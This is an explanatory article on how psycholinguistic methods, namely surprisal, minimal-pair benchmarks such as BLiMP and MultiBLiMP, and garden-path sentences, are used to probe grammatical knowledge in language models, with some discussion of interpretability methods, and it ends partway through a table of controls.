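# Garden-path sentences, priming and surprisal as behavioral probes of language models

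## How reading experiments became tests of language models

Psycholinguistics is the study of how people produce and understand language. Much of its evidence is indirect, because nobody can watch a reader build the structure of a sentence. Researchers instead measure something observable, usually the time a person spends on each word, and infer the mental process from it. In self-paced reading, for example, a person presses a key to reveal each word, which gives a reading time for every word. If readers slow down at a word in one sentence but not in a well-chosen control sentence, something about the first sentence made that word harder.

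Since the late 2010s, researchers have run the same experiments on language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and researchers use these probabilities in place of reading times. A model's reading time isn't useful because it does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for an easy word as for a hard one. These experiments are behavioral probes, meaning that researchers use only a model's outputs or output probabilities to draw conclusions about how it processes text.

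### From token probabilities to surprisal

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common strings of characters such as whole words, punctuation marks or fragments. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, the layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that all the numbers are positive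 and add up to 1. These numbers are the probabilities of each possible next token, given the text so far.

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | preceding tokens)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A token with probability 1 has 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

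Words often span several tokens. A word's probability is then the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. If a word has two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, its probability is 1/8 and its surprisal is 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

Many published studies missed a problem with simply adding up the surprisals of a word's tokens. The tokenizers of GPT models and many others attach the space to the front of a token, so the sum leaves out the event that the word ends. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". The tokens of "matron" are "mat" and "ron", so under simple addition "matron" can never be more probable than "mat",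 which is absurd in this context. Some of the surprisal that belongs to "mat" is assigned to the next word, "in", because "in" has to compete with the very likely "ron". Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found the same error independently. The correction multiplies the word's probability by the chance that a new word starts right after it and divides by the chance that a new word starts right before it. When Pimentel and Meister reran two earlier analyses with the correction, the measured quantities changed significantly but the conclusions did not.

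The experiments use the difference between two surprisals. For example, if a model gives a word a probability of 1/4 in one sentence and 1/64 in another that differs in a single respect, the surprisals are 2 bits and 6 bits, so the effect is 4 bits. A difference in bits corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, and 4 bits means that the word became 2⁴ = 16 times less probable. A drop from 1/1,000 to 1/16,000 is also 4 bits, which puts common and rare words on one scale.

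### The logic of the experiments

Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) gave an early statement of the whole approach in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*. They treated the network as a participant in the experiment, with surprisal as the analogue of human reading time. They credited Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) with introducing this style of test in a study of subject-verb agreement.

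In "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office", the word "As" means that a main clause must follow. Futrell and colleagues tested whether a network keeps track of that requirement until the comma. They wrote 23 sets of four sentences. Within each set, the sentences differed only in whether they began with "As" and whether a main clause followed the first clause. If the network does keep track, starting with "As" should lower the surprisal of "the nurse walked into the office". It should also raise the surprisal of ending the sentence at "textbook", because the sentence is then incomplete.

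All four networks in the study passed the main-clause test, but only two showed the penalty for stopping early: one trained on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, and one that explicitly parses the sentence as it goes. Futrell and colleagues suggested that a model needs either a lot of data or explicit syntax to represent the requirement fully. That fits their results imperfectly, since the network with the most data, about 800 million tokens, showed no significant penalty. If they had measured only the main clause, all four networks would have looked equally competent.

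Nearly every experiment in this tradition follows the same steps. The researcher writes conditions that differ in only one property, predicts how surprisal should differ if the model is in a certain hidden state, measures the difference, and infers the state. "Hidden state" here means whatever the model represents about the sentence so far, such as that a clause is still open or that a certain noun is the subject. The inference needs a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how the measurement relates to the process being studied. Futrell and colleagues assumed that certain words will be surprising only if the model already represents a certain structure. Most of the later disputes are about whether those words could be surprising without that representation.

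Many of these tests use one of three phenomena. The start of a garden-path sentence suggests one structure, but the rest requires another. In "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle", the vet first looks like the one the dog scratched. In agreement attraction, a nearby noun interferes with the verb's agreement, as when "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets" makes "were" more likely where the grammar requires "was". In structural priming, a sentence structure becomes more likely after a recent sentence with the same structure. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) uses structural priming to look for abstract grammar in models.

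### Looking inside the model

Researchers often have to infer what happens in a human reader's mind from the reader's behavior. But anyone who has a language model's weights (the numbers set during training) can record everything the model computes, including its activations, which are the values its layers produce as they process a text.

Researchers often train a small classifier to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a language model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes how this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many kinds of information in activations. It also cautions that researchers must think carefully about what they can conclude from finding that information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates the problem with block letters thrown into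 a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might recover the word they spell from the ripples, even though the pond does not represent the word.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that addresses this by learning to express each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. These entries are called features, and people can often label them. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Finding a feature does not by itself solve the pond problem.

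To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to intervene causally, altering an internal activation and measuring how the output changes. Millière and Buckner explain the most common version, activation patching, with prompts about capitals. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin". Finally, they run the Germany prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value from the France run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses for the answer. Repeating this over many components can isolate a circuit, a set of components and connections that accounts for the model's behavior on a task. Researchers have since found a circuit for garden-path sentences.

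*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the evidence about machine cognition into three kinds: behavioral (what the model does), representational (what its activations encode) and mechanistic (what it causally uses). The book ranks mechanistic evidence as the strongest but finds that behavioral evidence is the most common everywhere.

### Marr's levels of analysis

To relate these kinds of evidence, researchers often use the three levels of understanding an information-processing system that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. For example, a cash register's computational problem is adding prices. Its algorithm might be to add digit by digit and carry,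 and its implementation might be gears or a chip.

Researchers disagree about where language model research falls on this scheme. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place behavioral experiments at the algorithmic level and the study of circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, by analogy with psychology and neuroscience. Millière and Buckner place circuits at the algorithmic level, because a circuit describes a flow of information and abstracts away from the hardware. The second placement seems more natural for software, but the choice of label matters little.

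Two systems can agree at one level of description and differ at another. Earlier analyses of small networks that do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) had described different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies a single, more abstract solution behind them. A behavioral experiment on such networks could correctly identify the abstract solution without revealing the circuits. *Position* (2026) proposes dividing the work along these lines, with behavioral tests identifying a pattern and studies of internals explaining how the model produces it.

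### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a language model resembles human readers is a different question from whether an experiment correctly identifies what the model computes. Papers in this field often shift from one to the other, partly because they use the same sentences and surprisal values to study both.

The two questions need different linking hypotheses. To compare a model with people, a researcher has to assume that surprisal reflects reading difficulty, which is the central claim of surprisal theory. To study the model itself, the researcher has to assume that surprisal reveals a state inside the model, an assumption that doesn't involve human readers. For example, a network could commit firmly to the wrong reading of a garden-path sentence, yet its surprisal could predict a far smaller slowdown than people show. It would then be a poor model of human readers, but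 the claim that it committed to the wrong reading could still be true.

We can learn little about a model's mechanism from a close match with people. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three small models, GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, on 3,085 sentences that people had completed with a final word. The final-layer probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92. The researchers then applied each model's output step to its earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see how the predictions developed. In Pythia, the probabilities of people's completions rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 they changed sharply at the very end.

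Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that the models compute surprisal in very different ways. Some of the difference may come from the lens used to examine them. Pythia uses separate matrices to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, whereas the other two models use one matrix for both, and the researchers think this explains why Pythia's early layers yield so few real words under the lens. Even allowing for this, the result is a reason not to infer a mechanism from a correlation.

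Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) take a similar view from the perspective of psychology in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, arguing that researchers should treat a good fit to human behavior as the starting point for investigating mechanism. Futrell's emphasis has also shifted. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) still cite careful behavioral tests as evidence that language models represent hierarchical structure, but they give more weight to trained classifiers and causal interventions.

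### Three tests of validity

For the question of what the model computes, an experiment has to get past three obstacles.

A reading experiment used to test a language model needs controls that exclude simpler explanations. Oh and Schuler studied garden-path sentences whose unambiguous versions differ only by a comma. GPT-2 models gave a high probability to a comma just before the disambiguating word, the word at which the first reading becomes impossible. When a space appeared instead, the standard calculation wrongly counted the surprise at the missing comma as part of the surprise at the disambiguating word. Correcting this error reduced the predicted slowdown at the two words after the disambiguating word for nearly every model size, so part of the apparent difficulty of reanalyzing the sentence had come from the calculation. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) describes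 a more general check, whether the difference in perplexity between two nearly identical sentences comes from the words that linguistic theory predicts. Current models often depart from that prediction.

The result must also generalize to new constructions and other models. A well-known failure comes from tests of whether models can track what other people believe. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and should wrongly expect chocolate. As Keller and Eisenmann recount, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5, now an old model, could pass such stories but fail when he made the bag transparent, so passing the original had not shown that the model could track beliefs. However, a model can also fail a new version for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Later researchers removed many of these errors by spelling out what a transparent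 bag allows a person to see.

Finally, interventions on the model's internals must agree with the behavioral conclusion. If surprisal suggests that a model has parsed "the vet" as the object of "scratched", then changing the activations that encode this reading should change the surprisal of "took off". Finding the reading with a trained classifier is not enough. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that recoverable information may play no part in the model's choice. It also notes that a failed search rules out only what the method used could have detected.

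Interventions can mislead too. *Perturbation* (2026) reports that distributed alignment search, a method that learns from labeled examples where in the activations to intervene, finds high-level structure even in untrained models, which cannot have learned any grammar. An intervention therefore needs a control, such as the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network. It also requires access to the weights, which the developers of many leading models do not release, so outside researchers studying those models can use only controls and tests of generalization.

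## Testing grammar with minimal pairs

The simplest of these experiments uses a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested. For example, "The cats annoy Tim" is grammatical, but "The cats annoys Tim" is not. A language model passes the item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Researchers call the method targeted syntactic evaluation because each set of pairs targets one rule of grammar.

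### One test, step by step

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 English pairs, including the one about Tim. Linguists wrote a template for each of 67 contrasts, fixing the order of the phrases. A program then generated 1,000 pairs per contrast by filling the template from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, using notes on each word's grammar and meaning to decide which words can go together. Twenty people judged five pairs from each contrast. The majority agreed with the intended answer for 96.4% of the pairs. Individuals agreed with it in 88.6% of their judgments, and this second figure serves as the human score.

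To test a model, the researcher adds up the surprisals of the tokens in each sentence. If "The cats annoy Tim" totals 31 bits and "The cats annoys Tim" totals 38, the model passes by 7 bits. Its accuracy on the contrast is the share of the 1,000 pairs that it passes by any margin, and guessing would give 50%.

### Whole sentences, single words and interactions

A whole-sentence score includes the words that come after the error. "Are numerous" is a far more common phrase than "is numerous", so a model could assign a higher probability to "The cats are numerous" than to "The cats is numerous" without having predicted "are" after "The cats". Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the probabilities of "are" and "is" after the same beginning. They can also keep the word and change the beginning, comparing the surprisal of "eats" after "The cat" and after "The cats".

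Warstadt and colleagues tried all three methods on suitable parts of BLiMP and got similar averages, though results for individual contrasts sometimes differed. Transformer-XL, an early transformer, did much worse on agreement under whole-sentence scoring, apparently because the irrelevant end of the sentence often reversed a correct preference at the critical word. The choice of method hardly affects a benchmark average, but it can change the conclusion about a single rule.

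Word frequency is harder to remove. "Is" is more common than "are", so a model may favor "is" everywhere. A 2×2 design controls for this by crossing two properties to make four sentences. The invented surprisals below are for two models, one that responds only to word frequency and one that also tracks the subject.

| Model | Beginning of the sentence | "is" | "are" | "are" minus "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
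| Frequency only | The author next to the senators | 3 bits | 5 bits | 2 bits |
| Frequency only | The authors next to the senator | 3 bits | 5 bits | 2 bits |
| Frequency and subject | The author next to the senators | 3 bits | 8 bits | 5 bits |
| Frequency and subject | The authors next to the senator | 6 bits | 5 bits | −1 bit |

Both models favor "is" after the singular subject, so both would get a perfect score on a test with only singular subjects. The interaction, which is the difference between the two differences, is 2 − 2 = 0 bits for the frequency-only model and 5 − (−1) = 6 bits for the other. The 2-bit advantage of "is" cancels out because it occurs with both subjects, leaving twice the 3-bit penalty for a wrong verb. This works only if frequency adds the same number of bits in both contexts, which is only approximately true.

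*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) assembles 34 test suites, mostly with 2×2 designs, which researchers now call SyntaxGym. One suite includes "What he did after coming in from the rain was eat a hot meal" and "What he devoured after coming in from the rain was a hot meal". The phrase "eat a hot meal" should be less surprising after "did" than after "devoured", and "a hot meal" should be less surprising after "devoured". A model gets credit for an item only if all the predictions hold, so guessing scores about 25% across the suites. Hu and colleagues designed most suites so that a model that only counts five-word sequences cannot score above chance.

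The size of an interaction is also informative. Futrell and colleagues added material to the opening clause of their sentences about the doctor and the nurse. As the additions grew longer and more complex, the interaction shrank in the network trained on Wikipedia, which means that the network's expectation of a main clause faded gradually.

### From English agreement to 101 languages

The early results conflicted. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) studied LSTMs, a type of network that reads one word at a time and has largely been replaced by transformers. LSTMs learned agreement well when trained specifically to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. Those trained only to predict the next word made far more errors, and the researchers concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn such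 rules.

Two years later, *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) found that networks trained on next-word prediction could reliably predict long-distance agreement in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. In Italian, the networks were nearly as accurate as people. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) extended the tests beyond subject-verb agreement to reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and to negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that usually need a negation nearby. BLiMP then covered 12 areas of grammar. The table gives some of its first results, in percent.

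| | All areas | Reflexive agreement | Subject-verb agreement | Irregular forms | Negative polarity | Islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word counts | 61.2 | 47.9 | 60.3 | 79.5 | 45.5 | 57.2 |
| LSTM | 69.8 | 91.7 | 80.1 | 89.1 | 51.7 | 46.6 |
| Transformer-XL | 69.6 | 94.1 | 76.0 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 48.4 |
| GPT-2 | 81.5 | 99.6 | 89.0 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 70.6 |
| People | 88.6 | 97.5 | 90.9 | 97.0 | 88.1 | 84.9 |

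Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of, which is why "Which is John fixing bikes?" is wrong. Warstadt and colleagues estimated from the learning curves of the LSTM and Transformer-XL that these two designs would need well over 10²⁰ tokens of training text to match people on the hardest areas. GPT-2, trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, was far ahead of both.

In SyntaxGym, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 1 million to 42 million tokens. The networks that predicted ordinary text best did not reliably score best on the grammar test suites, and the type of model affected scores more than the amount of training text. GPT-2's strong results came partly from a tokenizer built on a much larger corpus. Its scores fell sharply when the researchers made it work with whole words instead.

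Most recent work is multilingual. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) built *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a set of more than 128,000 agreement pairs in 101 languages. They took real sentences from grammatically annotated collections and changed the number, person or gender of a word. They first used counts from those collections to check whether agreement was obligatory. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, so both sentences in such a pair would be grammatical.

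Of the 42 models tested, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did best, with an average accuracy of 90.2%. Both reached about 98% on the 10% of languages with the most text on the web, but only 81% and 78%, respectively, on the 60% with the least. Much smaller models, each trained on a single language, significantly outperformed all the large ones in 14 languages. Further training to turn a model into a chatbot lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

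Work from late 2026 also finds that training in the language matters more than model size. In *TatBLiMP* (Saetov and Gaynullin, 2026), two small Tatar models, one with 125 million parameters, score about 97%, while multilingual models with 30 to 120 billion parameters score 80–92%. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items in 33 languages. Gemma 3 27B scored highest, but mid-sized Llama and Qwen models did no better than tiny models trained on 100 megabytes of a single language.

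In *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) show how much a model's score depends on the test items. They wrote Romanian pairs for 50 phenomena by hand, generated thousands more with Claude Opus 5.5, and kept those that human judges accepted. They also tested models on the Romanian part of MultiBLiMP, which covers only agreement.

| Accuracy in percent | Handwritten pairs | Generated pairs | MultiBLiMP agreement pairs |
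|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | – | – |
| RoBERT (Romanian) | 92 | 95 | 98 |
| RoGPT2 (Romanian) | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| EuroLLM 9B (multilingual) | 82 | 91 | 96 |
| Salamandra 7B (multilingual) | 82 | 90 | 94 |

The multilingual models score nearly as well as the Romanian ones on agreement, but on the handwritten pairs they trail them by 8 to 10 points and people by 14. A score above 90% on agreement is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles the rest of a language's grammar. All the models named in these multilingual results have public weights, so the results don't show how the strongest closed systems of late 2026 would do.

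### What a high score supports

A model can pass a minimal pair for reasons that have little to do with the grammatical rule being tested. In the BLiMP results, a model that counts five-word sequences scored 79.5% on irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken", slightly higher than Transformer-XL. GPT-2's 84% on these forms is therefore weak evidence of grammatical knowledge. Its 99.6% on reflexive agreement is much better evidence, because the counting model scored at chance there.

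The templates are another weakness. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) points out that BLiMP's sentences often have little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that implausible sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers" do no harm, because both members of a pair are equally implausible. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the complaint about structure, since a thousand pairs from one template mostly repeat the same test with different words.

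The choice of verbs also affects the results. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) replaced the usual short list of hand-picked verbs with a much wider range. Models did well when verbs were weighted by how likely the model was to produce them, but equal weighting showed that they still struggled with agreement on unlikely verbs. The weighted score is therefore a reliable guide to whether a model will write grammatical text, but it isn't evidence that the model applies the agreement rule to every verb.

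Minimal pairs that test opposite sides of a rule can show that a model has learned only part of it. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", the word "what" stands for the thing found, so "find" can't have another object. If "that" replaces "what", "find" needs an object. All the models in the BLiMP study more or less succeeded when the wrong sentence had an extra object, but they failed when it was missing one. A model that had learned how the two words differ should pass both kinds of pair.

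Nonsense sentences are the best way to address the objection that models succeed by using shallow cues. Gulordava and colleagues included items such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously". Meaning does not help predict "sleep" here, and the nearest noun, "chair", favors the wrong form, "sleeps". A network that succeeds on such items cannot be relying only on familiar word combinations. Its success does not by itself show how it finds the subject, which is the question studied in experiments on agreement attraction.

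Controlled 2×2 designs also have problems. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) criticizes some SyntaxGym items about question words and the gaps they leave. At the word that researchers score, the sentence could still continue grammatically in every condition, so a model that shows no rise in surprisal has made no mistake. The suites are also small, with about 20 to 40 items per pattern compared with BLiMP's 1,000, so they can miss modest differences between models.

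Length is a further confound, because every additional word lowers a sentence's probability. Even two sentences with the same number of words can differ in tokens. Jumelet and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when the tokenizer split the correct verb into more pieces than the wrong one. A common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = [log P(sentence) − Σ log P(word)] / number of words

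Here P(word) is the word's frequency regardless of context. Subtracting it keeps rare words from lowering the score, and dividing by the number of words adjusts for length. Some researchers count tokens instead of words. Popa and colleagues used SLOR for all their Romanian results.

### Can probability measure grammaticality?

The most basic objection is that probability and grammaticality are different things. In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky illustrated this with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which was extremely improbable but clearly grammatical. Evelina Leivada and colleagues make a modern version of the objection. People can judge a sentence without seeing the other one in its pair, so if a model's probabilities reflect grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it. No one has found such a threshold.

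Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a simple model of how text comes about. A writer has a message *m* and usually expresses it grammatically, but occasionally makes an error, with a small probability ε. For a closely matched pair, this gives approximately:

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(*m*)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(*m*) + log ε + a constant

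The probability of the message appears in both lines, so subtracting one line from the other cancels it and leaves a difference that depends on the error.

The same equations explain why a threshold fails. If an error adds 7 bits of surprisal, it might raise a common message from 30 bits to 37 and a rare one from 45 to 52. The common message with an error is then still more probable than the rare message without one. GPT-2, for example, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

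Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was weaker when their meanings differed more. Differences in probability also tracked differences in human acceptability ratings. In English, this link weakened as the pairs became less closely matched, but the Chinese data showed no clear weakening.

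Finally, they pooled all the English sentences and tried five scoring formulas, including SLOR. The best formula separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUC of at most 0.75. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.75 means 75% accuracy on unmatched pairs. The same models got about 80% on matched pairs. The gap is smaller than a reader might expect from the phrase "poor separation", although the two figures cover somewhat different sentences.

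This reply seems to answer the threshold argument. A model could have learned the grammar perfectly and still have no threshold, because a good model of text has to reflect what people tend to write about. But the equations don't show that a model's preference within a pair comes from grammar. A model that had only memorized common word sequences would also assign low probability to many errors, so the controls have to rule out memorization. Leivada and colleagues are also right that people can do something these probabilities don't capture, but that concerns how closely models resemble people.

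### Asking the model for a judgment

An alternative is to ask the model which sentence is grammatical, which researchers call metalinguistic prompting. Studies that used this method on GPT-3 found its grammar poor. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023 that such answers can't replace probability measurements because they may not match what the model represents internally. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model that has learned all the grammar there is but can't answer because it has never seen the word "grammatical".

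The case against prompting is weaker for larger models. Jumelet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which prompted judgments depended strongly on model size and, for larger models, outperformed direct comparisons of probability. A small or old model may score poorly on prompted judgments simply because it has trouble with the question.

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Some critics hold that language models capture only performance, but Millière (2024) considers this dismissal premature in *Language Models as Models of Language*. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure the two separately. It tested base and chat versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using minimal pairs in English, Chinese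 and German. Some pairs tested grammar and others tested meaning, such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" against "A cup adds air to a mixture".

He and colleagues compared three measures:

- For direct measurement, they checked which sentence had the higher probability.
- For prompting on grammar, they showed the model both sentences, asked which was better English, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2".
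- For the activation-based measure, they trained a simple classifier to tell acceptable from unacceptable sentences using the activations at the last token. As a control, they trained the same kind of classifier on random vectors and lowered the score if it did better than chance.

The classifiers scored highest, followed by direct measurement and then prompting. On syntax, the classifiers averaged 97% and prompting averaged 56.1%, barely above chance. Chat training improved the prompted grammar judgments but hardly changed the classifiers' scores, which suggests that it helped the models answer the question more than it taught them grammar. Scores on all three measures were higher for grammar than for meaning.

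He and colleagues conclude that even direct measurement underestimates competence and that the classifiers could serve as the ground truth. The data don't support that conclusion well. The classifiers learned from labeled sentences, and the English training sentences came from the same BLiMP templates as the test sentences. To distinguish "The truck has clearly tipped over" from "The truck has ever tipped over", a classifier could do well by detecting the word "ever". The random vectors contain no information about wording, so the control cannot rule out this shortcut. A high score also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. The gap between direct measurement and prompting is more convincing, since neither involves additional training.

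*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) applies the method outside grammar. Katz writes prompts that describe a task and a rating scale, such as 1 to 5, and stop just before the number. He then measures the surprisal of each number on the scale. The number with the lowest surprisal is the model's answer, and the entropy, which is the average surprisal weighted by probability, measures the model's uncertainty. On a five-point scale, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one number has all the probability, to about 2.3 bits, when all five are equally likely.

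Katz tried this on four kinds of task, including detecting figurative language and identifying causal statements. The curves had clear low points near the expected ratings, and entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous items. Although the model doesn't have to write out an answer, the method still depends on the model interpreting the question and the scale correctly, which is also the main weakness of prompted judgments.

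## Garden-path sentences as a test of a model's current reading

A garden-path sentence can show which structure a model's predictions favor while the sentence is still ambiguous, whereas a minimal pair shows which of two complete sentences is more probable under the model.

### Three ambiguities and their controls

Most English studies use three kinds of garden path. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, illustrate them with nearly the same words:

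| Ambiguity | Garden-path sentence | Control | First reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb or reduced relative | The girl fed the lamb remained calm | The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm | The girl gave the lamb food | Someone fed the lamb to the girl |
| Noun phrase or sentential complement | The girl found the lamb remained calm | The girl found that the lamb remained calm | The girl located the lamb | The girl learned that the lamb was still calm |
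| Noun phrase or zero complement | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained calm | The girl attacked the lamb | The girl attacked, and the lamb stayed calm |

A reduced relative clause leaves out its opening words, here "who was". A sentential complement is a whole clause that completes the verb's meaning, and a zero complement means the verb has no object.

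The disambiguating word is "remained" in every row and in each control, so a difference in surprisal can't come from how common the word is. People also slow down at this word, by far more than model surprisal predicts.

### One sentence, word by word

In "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm", "When" signals that a main clause will follow the first clause. "Attacked" can be used with or without an object, so "the lamb" could be its object or the subject of the main clause. Readers usually take it as the object. A model that does the same should assign a high probability to a comma after "lamb". But the next word, "remained", needs a subject, and "the lamb" is the only noun available, so the object reading fails. In the control sentence, a comma after "attacked" closes the first clause, so "the lamb" can only be a subject.

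Suppose that "remained" has a surprisal of 9 bits without the comma and 5 bits with it. The garden-path effect is then 4 bits. The model finds "remained" less likely without the comma, as we would expect if it had adopted the object reading. The effect doesn't show how strongly the model favored that reading, whether it also kept the other one, or which one it ended up with.

### Rival explanations of the spike

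A model might have committed to the object reading, or it might have kept both readings and given the object reading more weight. Timkey and colleagues express the second possibility as a weighted average:

P(word) = Σ P(reading) × P(word | reading)

With invented numbers, both kinds of model can produce the same 4-bit effect.

| | Keeps both readings | Keeps only the object reading | Either model, control sentence |
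|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the subject reading | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| P("remained") under the subject reading | 1/32 | – | 1/32 |
| P("remained") under the object reading | 0 | 1/512 | – |
| Surprisal of "remained" | 9 bits | 9 bits | 5 bits |
| Part due to a change of reading | 4 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Part due to the word itself | 5 bits | 9 bits | 5 bits |

The committed model gives "remained" a small probability even though the word is ungrammatical under its reading. This is realistic, because softmax never produces an exact zero.

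The last two rows follow a formula from earlier work that *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) also uses. It divides a word's surprisal into two parts. The first is how far the word shifts the probabilities of the possible structures (a Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the second is the word's average surprisal once the structure is known. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" differ mainly in the second part, since "table" is a strange word there but barely shifts the probabilities of the structures. In the invented example, a change of reading accounts for all of the garden-path effect in one model and none of it in the other.

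Timkey and colleagues could compare these cases directly because they used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict words and sentence structure together. They varied the number of candidate parses that a model kept after each word from 1 to 1,000. Garden-path effects were consistently larger when they allowed only parses with the first reading than when they ensured that the model had both readings. However, the smallest effects came from models that kept a single parse. Those models often had a poor parse of the control too, so "remained" was surprising in both versions. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a model kept both readings.

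Ordinary language models have no list of parses that a researcher could edit, but a researcher can look at what a model predicts after "When the girl attacked the lamb". If verbs get a substantial share of the probability, the model hasn't excluded the reading in which "the lamb" is the subject of the next clause. Outputs alone can't show whether the model has two separate analyses or a single blurred one, so researchers also have to examine the model's internals. Hanna and Mueller (2024) did this for small models in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* and found features for both readings.

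The size of the spike is also a poor measure of how strongly a model expected an object. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) measured that expectation right after the ambiguous verb by comparing the probabilities of "the" and a comma. The expectation correlated only weakly across sentences with the size of the garden-path effect (median correlation 0.22). This may be partly because the spike also depends on how well the disambiguating verb fits the correct reading.

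Local word statistics could explain the spike even if the model doesn't parse the sentence. Text like "attacked the lamb" seldom comes right before another verb, so a model that only tracks short sequences would also assign high surprisal to "remained". Punctuation could also explain the spike, since writers usually put a comma after an opening clause. The calculation error that Oh and Schuler identified can inflate the effect of punctuation.

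Ding's controls can separate these explanations. He built them to measure how a garden-path sentence affects the next sentence, but the same logic applies to the spike. The examples below adapt them to the lamb sentence.

| Control | Example | What a remaining spike would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Verb that can't take an object | When the girl slept the lamb remained calm | The missing comma is responsible |
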